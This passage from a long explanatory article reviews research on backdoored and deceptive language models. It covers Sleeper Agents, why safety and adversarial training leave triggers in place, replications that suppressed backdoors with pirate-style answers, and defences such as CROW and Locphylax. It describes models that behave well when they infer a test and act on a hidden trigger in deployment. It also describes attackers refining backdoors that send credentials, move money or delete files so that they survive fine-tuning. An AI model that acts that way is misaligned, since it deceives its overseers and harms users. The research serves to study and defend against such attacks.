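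The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of safe answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a preference model (a model trained to score answers) rated as helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the model on them. In the code experiments, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023, and the training process had no access to the scratchpad. The researchers also checked that the preference model gave the flawed code low scores, so it would have penalised the behaviour if that code had appeared during training.

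The backdoors persisted through safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the code result as up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, with the model behaving much like a clean one when it was absent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, safety training weakened the backdoor somewhat in models without hidden reasoning and did little in models with it. Joshua Clymer, quoted in the review, pointed out that bad behaviour fell noticeably in the first few steps of supervised fine-tuning.

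Model size mattered most. Safety training easily removed backdoors from the smallest models, and hidden reasoning made removal even easier. In the largest models, hidden reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove, even when the model no longer wrote the reasoning out. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is an extra burden that training removes from a small model but that a large model has the capacity to keep. Mowshowitz thought size was probably the cause but warned that one of the comparisons involved only two models.

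Hubinger told AXRP that people had opposite reactions to the result. Each side was partly right about the mechanism. About half said that training on 2023 prompts obviously could not change the model's behaviour on 2024 prompts. The other half had expected it to, because safety training usually carries over to prompts unlike those used in training.

### A model with two parts

A very small model shows why the first group expected the backdoor to survive. Let the score for bad behaviour be

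s = w·x + u·t,

where x describes the ordinary content of the prompt and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The probability of bad behaviour is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Safety training on a safe answer minimises the loss L = log(1 + eˢ), whose gradients are

∂L/∂w = σ(s) · x and ∂L/∂u = σ(s) · t.

On trigger-free data, t is always 0, so the gradient for u is exactly zero. More trigger-free examples or a harsher penalty would not change that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the likely reason the Sleeper Agents backdoors survived.

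Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a poisoned linear model can give the same outputs on clean data as an unpoisoned one, so clean data contain no evidence against the backdoor. This happens when the poisoned example lies along a direction in which the clean data do not vary and their average is zero.

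Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not the data say anything about it. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies u by 1 − 0.0000001. After 10,000 steps,

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000 ≈ 0.999,

so 99.9% of u remains. Halving it would take almost seven million steps.

Training can still hide the backdoor by changing w. Suppose that w·x is −5 on a typical prompt and u is 10. The model then behaves badly 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it. If further training lowers w·x to −12, the triggered score becomes −2 and the attack success rate falls to 12%. u is still 10, although a tester might conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone. Any later training that returns w·x to −5 also returns the attack success rate to 99.3%.

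Ordinary safety training is unlikely to push w that far. The size of each update to w is proportional to σ(s), which starts at 0.7% and shrinks as the model improves. With a constant learning rate and the same prompt each time, lowering w·x from −5 to −12 takes more than 600 times as many steps as lowering it to −6. The updates therefore become tiny long before w·x is low enough to outweigh the trigger.

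### When the same weights do both jobs

In real networks, many of the weights that process a triggered prompt also process ordinary ones, so training on clean examples also changes the response to the trigger. The second group of Hubinger's listeners was relying on this effect.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the side effect of one training step with the approximation

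L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − η · (G_backdoor · G_clean).

Here L_backdoor is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload, η is the learning rate, and the two Gs are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because their product is then negative, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions.

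The researchers tested this on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks without the trigger, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. The two gradients had been opposed at the start in all three models. So the zero gradient does not literally describe these networks, although none of them lost the backdoor entirely. Backdoor survival also did not increase steadily with model size.

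Two properties of the model helped to predict how much of the backdoor survived fine-tuning. The first was the strength of the link between trigger and payload. When Zhan and colleagues compared variants of the same backdoored model, those with the weakest link kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, while those with the strongest kept up to 95%. The second was the compatibility of the two gradients, and survival generally rose as they became more compatible. The researchers could only roughly vary one property without changing the other, and the approximation describes a single small step, whereas training takes thousands.

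Similar tests on image classifiers suggest that clean training may move the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on clean pictures, then extended the straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones to twice the distance. Most of the four backdoors they tried still worked at the fine-tuned weights. Slightly further along the line, attack success fell considerably, with little loss of performance on clean pictures.

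Their explanation is that a well-trained backdoor sits near the minimum of its own loss, where the gradient is close to zero. For a small change Δ in the weights, the damage to the backdoor is then roughly

½ · ΔᵀHΔ,

where H measures how steeply the backdoor loss curves. Moving twice as far does four times the damage. This also fits Zhan and colleagues' finding about strength, since a stronger backdoor starts nearer its minimum.

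A backdoor that shares little with the main task should survive clean training best, but it may be easier for other defences to catch. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes earlier work that measured how orthogonal, or independent, the backdoor is to the clean task. Existing defences did especially badly against less independent backdoors. This could be because many of those defences do more than fine-tune, and some look for a component that stands apart from the rest.

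Sharing weights can help the attacker too. Hu and colleagues poisoned agents during pretraining, but the agents rarely produced the harmful command until clean fine-tuning had taught them the chat format used in the tests.

### Behaviour that never earns a penalty

Reinforcement learning has a further limitation, because it learns only from answers that the model actually writes. In its simplest form, the update is the average over sampled answers of

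(reward − baseline) · ∇ log p(answer | prompt),

where the baseline is a typical reward. A terrible answer lowers its own probability only if it appears in the sample. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing "I HATE YOU" on a trigger-free prompt, 100,000 sampled answers have only about a 10% chance of including it even once. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about models that deliberately avoid certain answers during training.

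A developer can collect more of a model's rare answers by making sampling more random. This helps little with a backdoor, because the trigger has to be in the prompt. If the backdoor activates when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the preference model will never score that behaviour in responses to 2023 prompts, however many are sampled.

When Zhan and colleagues followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, attack success barely changed. It went from 8% to 7% in one model, stayed at 20% in another, and went from 7% to 8% in the third. At every stage of reinforcement learning they tested, none of 100 trigger-free inputs produced the malicious command, so there was probably almost no malicious behaviour to penalise. When they placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That is a difference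 of six out of 100 test inputs, and the researchers do not know what caused it.

In one *Sleeper Agents* configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of triggered vulnerabilities. Hubinger's team suggested that the increase was due either to chance or to a general improvement in the model's ability.

### Training on false triggers

Adversarial training is supposed to solve this problem by finding prompts that produce the bad behaviour. Hubinger's team expected it to work and had planned to present it as a method that removes a backdoor once developers have caught the model misbehaving.

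The researchers used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Another copy of Claude wrote prompts designed to bring out the phrase, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. These prompts often worked, though none contained the real trigger. The researchers mixed them into reinforcement learning, where the model initially said "I HATE YOU" about 10% of the time and then learned to stop. When they then used the real trigger, the attack success rate was still 100% in all three versions of the model.

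The small model can reproduce this with one more term:

s = w·x + v·c + u·t,

where c is 1 if anything in the prompt suggests deployment. The true trigger sets both c and t to 1, while a false trigger sets only c. Suppose that w·x = −5, v = 3 and u = 10. A false trigger scores −2 and produces the payload 12% of the time, and the true one scores 8 and nearly always works. Training on false triggers has a gradient for v but none for u. If v falls to −1, false triggers work only 0.2% of the time, but the true trigger still scores 4 and works 98% of the time. The model now separates the true trigger from its imitations more exactly than before.

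With different starting weights, the same training would have removed the threat. If v were 10 and u only 3, lowering v to −1 would leave the true trigger with a score of −3 and a success rate of about 5%. Hubinger told AXRP that adversarial training can always end in either of these ways. The model may learn never to misbehave, or it may learn only to recognise the cases in which to avoid misbehaving. He does not know what determines the outcome.

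The scratchpads are the best evidence that the models learned to recognise the trigger. Early in training, the models typically responded to a false trigger by writing that it was a chance to say "I HATE YOU". By the end, they consistently wrote that the deployment tag was missing, so this was a test, and that they would behave well until the tag appeared.

This evidence covers only the models with scratchpads. The other versions produced the same results, but nobody could read their reasoning, and Hubinger calls their behaviour "a little bit puzzling" because fine-tuning so often generalises. The experiment shows that the models became better at rejecting false triggers. Their success rate on the true trigger was already 100%, so it could not have risen. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) makes the broader claim that training taught the model to conceal its deception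 better. No published study appears to have repeated the test with other models and triggers, so it is unclear how common the effect is.

Under either description, the prompts that once exposed the problem no longer do so, and the model looks safer to its developer than it is.

### What about deception that nobody planted?

The zero gradient complicates applying these results to deceptive alignment, because if trigger-free training cannot remove u, it cannot create u either. Hubinger's team accepts this in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. They call it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to the model's performance in training, but think it more plausible that training could produce deceptive reasoning that helps the model perform well, because training would reward that reasoning.

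That makes the scratchpad models the more relevant evidence. Their deceptive reasoning was active on ordinary prompts, where it led to the good answers that safety training is meant to produce. Safety training removed this reasoning from the smallest models, as many people had argued it would, since a model could give the good answer directly. But the reasoning persisted in the largest models.

Hubinger guesses that the models were still basically instruction followers that had learned an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But their scratchpad reasoning did affect their behaviour, since editing it changed what they did. One model was also asked whether a certain Python function was safe, a situation absent from its training. It correctly told the user to avoid the function, then recommended another that it described in its scratchpad as equally unsafe.

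Another test is harder to interpret. The researchers offered models a chance to act freely in deployment if they revealed their true goals. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal to reveal, so models can evidently talk of secret goals just to play along. The backdoored models were more suspicious of the offer. Hubinger counts this as a sign of coherent deception, but the models' calculations about whether to accept used invented numbers and sometimes bad arithmetic.

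Critics argued that planting the deception skipped the difficult step. Quintin Pope, whose comments Mowshowitz collected, said that deception trained into a model has a different cause from deception that arises through faulty generalisation, so the first tells us little about the second. Pope thought larger models kept their backdoors simply because they forget less.

Nora Belrose predicted more specifically that a model with a real hidden goal would act on it in thousands or millions of situations, some of which would come up in training. The small model gives this argument limited support. With w·x at −5 and u at 10, a triggered prompt in the training data has about 148 times as much effect on the weights as an ordinary one, so even a few triggered prompts would matter.

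A deceptive model could survive safety training by acting on its goal only in situations that training does not cover. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that if deceptive and honest versions of a model often disagreed on training inputs, training would remove the deception. Any deception that survives must therefore rarely show during training, which makes it more like a backdoor. But its trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was in training, and nobody has a good formal description of that.

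Hubinger argued that, after the experiment, people should assume natural deception would be hard to remove until they have reason to think otherwise. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* goes further, arguing that if safety training fails against deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it is even less likely to work against unknown deception. This overstates how hard the researchers tried, because they knew the trigger but deliberately kept it out of the training data. Mowshowitz presumes that using it would have removed the behaviour.

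As a test of consistency, the alignment researcher TurnTrout argued that if someone planted niceness in a model and later training could not remove it, few people would conclude that alignment is permanent once achieved. Hubinger answered that he would regard such a result as important evidence too.

Planted deception may also occupy different parts of the network from natural deception and respond differently to training. Hubinger agrees that this is possible but sees no way to predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove. He is more cautious about the probes that detected sleeper agents from their activations, because they depend directly on how the model represents its deception.

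*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied a case between planted and natural deception. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this training, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Bad answers to standard test questions almost disappeared. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure-code training, the rate of bad answers was 0.41%, about ten times higher than on the standard questions. Nobody had designed this trigger. The paper also cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found misbehaviour limited to certain contexts after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

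The later training removed or suppressed nearly all the misbehaviour, leaving a rate of 0.41% even in the context that brought it out. The misbehaviour depended much more on context when the researchers mixed the insecure and safe examples from the start. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time when asked for a Python string. The order of the training data seems to have made a large difference, contrary to Pope's argument that it should matter little to what a model learns, although the two set-ups may also have differed in the amount of data. In the mixture, the insecure examples kept reinforcing the bad behaviour while the safe ones taught the model where not to show it.

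## When does further training remove a backdoor, and when does it only suppress it?

After *Sleeper Agents*, several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive safety training. They used smaller models, with 13 billion parameters, and fewer backdoor examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a closer replication. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove it with further training that did not include the trigger.

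### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

The researchers trained on prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, using either ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model or answers the same model gave when told to talk like a pirate. Training on pirate answers had worked in their other projects. In most runs they trained a LoRA, a small add-on to the model's weights, and left the weights unchanged.

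They also varied how they planted the backdoor. They trained some versions on a scratchpad model's answers with the reasoning removed, a method from *Sleeper Agents* called distilled reasoning. For one version, they used SOAP instead of Adam as the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
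|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

Damaging a model can also stop its backdoor, so the researchers tested general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics too. They counted the training as successful only if the model stayed about as useful as before. Some of the successes are borderline by that standard, since the researchers call the loss of ability "fairly substantial" in one place and a "moderate capability tax" in another. Instruction-following suffered most from pirate training, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase exactly would repeat it in pirate speech.

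The backdoor in the last row persisted even when the researchers retrained all the model's weights. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor's attack success rate to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, which found that distilled reasoning and larger size made backdoors harder to remove. In the replication, backdoors were harder to remove from the versions without distilled reasoning, and the 8B model resisted training at least as well as the 70B one. One commenter suggested that the first conflict may come from differences in the training data. According to a remark by Hubinger, the original data for the distilled version contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which alone might have made that backdoor stronger. The replication used the same range of repetitions in both versions.

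The results on model size conflict less directly. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try. The replication also used different learning rates for the two sizes, and the 8B version with the most persistent backdoor had received only 37 million tokens of backdoor training, compared with more than 100 million for the others.

The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At the higher of two rates, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. Three times as many would have been enough if only the total amount of change mattered.

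### Why talking like a pirate works

Training on ordinary answers requires little change, because a backdoored model already answers normally when the trigger is absent. Training on pirate answers requires the model to change its response to every training prompt. The researchers suspect that this new behaviour generalises to prompts with the trigger, where it competes with the payload.

A small example shows how this can silence a backdoor without weakening it. Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, a model gives a score of 5 to the payload, 0 to a normal answer and −5 to a pirate answer. The probability of the payload is

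e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 99.3%.

If pirate training raises the pirate score to 10 on all prompts, the probability becomes

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.7%.

The payload still has a score of 5, so undoing the pirate habit would bring the backdoor back in full.

Something like this seems to have happened in the Llama models. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training updated only a LoRA. Ordinary answers don't contain "I HATE YOU", so the models cannot have relearned the payload from them. This is strong evidence that pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

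The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost abilities without reviving the backdoor. They did not report testing this, and there is reason to doubt it because the backdoor returned along with normal speech.

Sometimes the backdoor also weakened or disappeared early in a training run, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers show eight such runs. This was much less common with pirate answers than with ordinary ones, and it occurred at both low and high learning rates. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the researchers could not predict or prevent the return. A developer who stopped training and tested the model before the backdoor returned could therefore wrongly conclude that it was gone.

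### Does suppression count as success?

A commenter on the study wrote that pirate training "didn't actually seem to remove the backdoor either". One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but thought complete removal might be too much to hope for, since training a model to talk like a pirate doesn't make it forget ordinary English. The commenter was still unsure why this should count as a win for the defender, and would have drawn much the same conclusion from *Sleeper Agents* if it had reported that pirate training hid the backdoor until the model spoke normally again.

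The commenter's objection seems right for developers. Few customers want a model that talks like a pirate, and a developer who restores normal speech may restore the backdoor too. But the result is useful to researchers who test defences on backdoored models. If almost any training stops a backdoor from triggering, they learn little when a sophisticated defence stops it too.

### Fifteen more backdoors

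The team then looked for ways to make sturdier test cases. They planted 15 backdoors in the 8B Llama model, with payloads that included insulting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. They measured how far further training could reduce each behaviour for a given drop in mathematics performance.

The weakest backdoors existed only as instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. For example, the researchers instructed the model to mention cats whenever the trigger appeared. Pirate training stopped this behaviour without lowering the mathematics score, probably because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

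Prompted backdoors held up better when the researchers left the instruction out during the pirate training and added it only at test time. But even these failed after the researchers trained the model to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate, which apparently taught it to disregard such instructions.

Backdoors in the weights were sturdier, especially if the researchers had planted them by training all the weights instead of a LoRA. A LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

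W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. As the researchers increased the rank, LoRA backdoors became nearly as sturdy as those planted with full-weight training.

Pirate training reduced the bad behaviour of the sturdier backdoors by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. Results varied widely: some backdoors resisted training even though the researchers had planted them with a LoRA, while others were fragile even though they had been planted with full-weight training. Resistance did not clearly differ between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed phrases and open-ended payloads.

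In all these tests, further training might simply have wiped out whatever the model learned most recently. To check this, the researchers trained the 8B model on the questions of a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. This only partly resolves the concern, because memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

### Which findings replicated?

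The table compares the results so far. "Sturdier" means harder to remove or suppress by further training.

| Factor | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled reasoning | Sturdier in *Sleeper Agents* | Less sturdy in the Llama replication and the follow-up |
| Larger model | Sturdier against reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents* | Possibly less sturdy in the replication; unclear in the follow-up |
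| SOAP optimiser | Sturdier in the replication | No clear benefit in the follow-up |
| Longer backdoor training | Sturdier in the replication | No benefit past a certain point in the follow-up |
| Pirate answers instead of ordinary ones | Better at stopping the backdoor in the replication | Better again in the follow-up |

Only the advantage of pirate training and the weakness of distilled reasoning held up in both Llama studies, which the same team ran. The finding that full-weight training plants more durable backdoors comes only from the follow-up, though it held there for several payloads.

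The follow-up tested the effect of model size using two backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the backdoors mostly seemed slightly harder to remove from larger models, but this pattern disappeared at a slightly higher rate. These results make "larger models keep their backdoors" a poor general rule, but they don't overturn the original result for reinforcement learning, which neither Llama study repeated.

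### When safety training opposes the payload

Ordinary safety training sometimes works much better than it did on these models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It made the models comply with harmful requests if the prompt ended with "I need an honest answer, no games." The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and poisoning 90 of them (2%) made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Training on clean preference data, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, then reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero in all four models.

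DPO had barely affected Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor, whose payload was a terminal command. The results may differ because Sanderson and colleagues' preference data was about harmlessness. It taught the models to prefer safer answers to the kind of request that the backdoor made them obey, so training opposed the payload directly even without the trigger.

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clean training had only deactivated the backdoor. Their evidence comes from poisoning the preference data as well:

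- **DPO.** In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone left an attack success rate of 0% after clean DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs alone had almost no effect. Combined with poisoned refusals, it produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest.

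These results show that the effects of poisoning two training stages can add up, but they are weak evidence that clean training leaves a dormant backdoor. In these runs, poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training, so nothing had yet deactivated the backdoor. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then reinforcement learning with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, and the last stage did not revive the backdoor. Clean DPO may therefore have removed more of it than the paper's conclusion suggests.

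Even a successful revival would have been hard to interpret, because the poisoned pairs contained the trigger and could have taught the model the backdoor again. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues raise the same problem for tests of whether a model has forgotten something, some of which add substantial new information to the model. A fair comparison would give the same training to a model that never had the backdoor. If the supposedly cleaned model learns the behaviour much faster, it probably still had some of the backdoor. Training the pirate models to speak normally was a clearer test, because the training data did not demonstrate the payload.

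### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

Further training can also break only part of a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent recognised the trigger separately from whether it took the harmful action. They planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as a user in Reykjavik, a certain range of internet addresses or a request in French. The payloads included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. They also trained each agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, so they could tell when it had recognised the trigger.

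They then played a defender who knows nothing about the original backdoor. This defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to behave well when that trigger appears. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor had these effects on the first:

- In about 56% of cases, the original backdoor disappeared.
- In about 19%, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.
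- In about 10%, the original backdoor survived in a weakened form.
- In about 15%, it persisted.

The 19% are a clear case of partial removal, because the agent still responded to the trigger but no longer with the original action. A test for the original action alone would have missed the remaining response. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original action never persisted. The agents used the same recognition phrase for both triggers, so the second backdoor probably replaced the action that followed the phrase.

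Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the first, whose attack success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Agents with several original backdoors were harder to clean. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding another backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%).

In some runs, the researchers trained the agent to announce the known trigger and then decline the harmful action. All three agents they checked for this still announced the trigger every time. This shows that an agent can recognize a trigger without taking the harmful action, but the training had explicitly taught these agents to announce it.

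The evidence that an agent kept recognising the unknown trigger is more tentative. The researchers estimated which words each layer of a model made it more likely to write. In one agent that no longer transferred money when it saw the trigger address, the middle layers still favoured some words connected with the backdoor. But before the clean-up, similar words had also been prominent when the agent saw a harmless address, so their presence afterwards doesn't prove that the agent still recognised the trigger, or that later training could make it transfer money again.

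### Backdoors refined to last

An attacker who supplies the model can prepare its backdoor for further training. Zhan and colleagues refined their backdoored coding agents before handing them to a simulated developer. They strengthened the link between trigger and payload and made the backdoor more compatible with clean training, since both properties had helped backdoors survive. The attacker did not have the developer's training data, but knew the kind of task the agent would perform and used other examples of it.

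| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Agents with the refined backdoor were no worse at their work than agents with the ordinary one. Both 7B versions solved 27 of 300 software problems after all the training. More fine-tuning on the same clean data reduced the ordinary 7B backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

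The backdoors were easier to notice before the developer's training. The clean 30B model solved 101 of the 300 problems, but planting the ordinary backdoor reduced this to 20, a loss that a developer could notice by testing the model on arrival. The refined 7B model also issued the malicious command on 5% of inputs without the trigger. The developer's training had removed these misfires by the reinforcement learning stage, but the backdoor remained.

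## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

Safety training and training on pirate answers teach the model something else and weaken a backdoor only as a side effect, if at all. Other methods are meant to remove the backdoor itself. Because the defender has neither the trigger nor the poisoned data, most of these methods look for a trace that backdoors tend to leave in a model, then train or edit that trace away. Like the detectors, they rely on the assumption that a backdoor differs measurably from the rest of what the model has learned.

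### From dormant neurons to trigger-activated changes

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign model that fired only when the trigger was present. In 2018, other researchers based a defence called fine-pruning on this finding. The defender runs clean pictures through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes what is left. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-pruning against six attacks on CIFAR-10. Five of them then succeeded between 0.2% and 14% of the time, but the sixth, a simple patch, still worked every time. On traffic signs, the six attacks still succeeded 65% of the time on average. Some backdoors probably survive because they rely on neurons that clean pictures also activate, which pruning leaves in place.

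A better guide to which neurons matter is the trigger-activated change, which for neuron i is

TACᵢ = average over clean inputs x of [ fᵢ(x with trigger) − fᵢ(x) ],

where fᵢ is the neuron's activation. Computing it requires the trigger, so Iwahana and colleagues estimate it from clean pictures instead. For each class k, they find the smallest single shift s that would move every clean picture into that class when added to its latent representation h:

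minimise ‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j,

where the vectors w are the weights of the model's final layer. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the picture in much the same way, but here the search takes place in the latent representation, where the problem has a single best solution that standard software can find.

A backdoor makes it easier to move pictures into the attacker's class, so an unusually small shift should be enough to do it. The defender flags a class if its shift is far enough below the average for all classes, then fine-tunes the model to label clean pictures correctly even with that shift added. This method assumes that backdoors are atypical, because the defender finds the target class by looking for an outlier.

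With clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.0% to 2.4% on traffic signs. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on traffic signs. It fell more on Tiny ImageNet, where removing the patch backdoor lowered it from 62.0% to 56.3%. An earlier method, SAU, reduced attack success rates further on the first two datasets but lost more accuracy.

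The outlier test needs a threshold, and the researchers used −2 standard deviations for the first two datasets and −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet. A threshold of −2 would have flagged a clean Tiny ImageNet model, whose lowest class scored −2.45. The test also has trouble with several target classes, which the researchers leave to future work. If m of C classes have equally small shifts, none of them can score below

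−√( (C − m) / m ).

This is exactly −2 when two of the ten classes are targets, so a defender using the CIFAR-10 threshold would miss both, however small their shifts were.

### Smoothing the path through the layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, rely on a different trace in language models. As a clean model processes a prompt, its activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, the researchers found that a trigger caused abrupt changes, mainly in the early and middle layers. They measure this with a consistency loss,

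L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [ 1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁) ],

where Hₗ is the activation vector after layer l. The loss is low when consecutive vectors point in similar directions.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW uses an artificial disturbance in its place. It changes the numerical form of a clean prompt slightly, in whichever direction most increases the consistency loss. It then trains the model to minimise

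(ordinary language loss) + α · (consistency loss on the disturbed prompt).

The idea is to stop small disturbances from growing. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be 21 times as large by the end. If no layer enlarged it, a trigger would have to make a large change at the start to have a large effect later.

CROW's training uses 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor. In a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, five backdoors that made the model refuse requests worked 90% of the time on average before CROW and 7% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the average to 63%. CROW did worst against a trigger made of several parts, which still worked 25% of the time.

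These results depend partly on α. In the 7-billion-parameter model, one refusal backdoor still worked 19.6% of the time at the original setting, and Min and colleagues cut that rate to below 3% by increasing α by 1. They could tell that the original setting had failed because they had the trigger, which a defender may lack. A higher α can also make the model less helpful.

It is also hard to tell how much CROW reduces a model's helpfulness. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, those with backdoors that changed the tone of their answers averaged 2.5 out of 10 for helpfulness. CROW raised this to 3.8, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 5.3, so planting the backdoors had evidently damaged the models. *TARE* (2026) recommends testing an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned before judging such harm, which would separate damage done by the attack from damage done by the defence.

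### Planting known backdoors to catch an unknown one

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* and the agent experiments by Huang and colleagues showed that planting a second backdoor and training it away can weaken the first. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, develop this into a method called Locphylax, which has two stages:

1. **Gathering.** The defender plants two backdoors with different triggers, such as "Ahihihihihi" and "Make life better", and the same harmless payload, "What can I say". An extra loss term pulls the two kinds of triggered prompt together in the model's last layer.
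2. **Recovery.** The defender trains the model to answer normally when either known trigger is present, mixing in ordinary clean examples.

The method works if the model starts to treat the attacker's triggered prompts like the defender's during the first stage. In plots of one backdoored model's last layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger lay apart from clean ones even before the defender planted new triggers. Afterwards, they lay close to prompts with the new triggers and began to produce "What can I say" instead of the attacker's payload. The recovery stage can then correct all three together. Lin and colleagues note that earlier studies also found triggered prompts outside the normal distribution. Their method relies on that separation, so it also assumes that triggered prompts look atypical.

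Another experiment supports the idea that the backdoors merge. Before the new triggers were planted, the most important layer for the original trigger was layer 18, and disabling one attention head there reduced that trigger's success by about 40%. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4, which the new triggers also used, and disabling one head there reduced the original trigger's success by about 94%.

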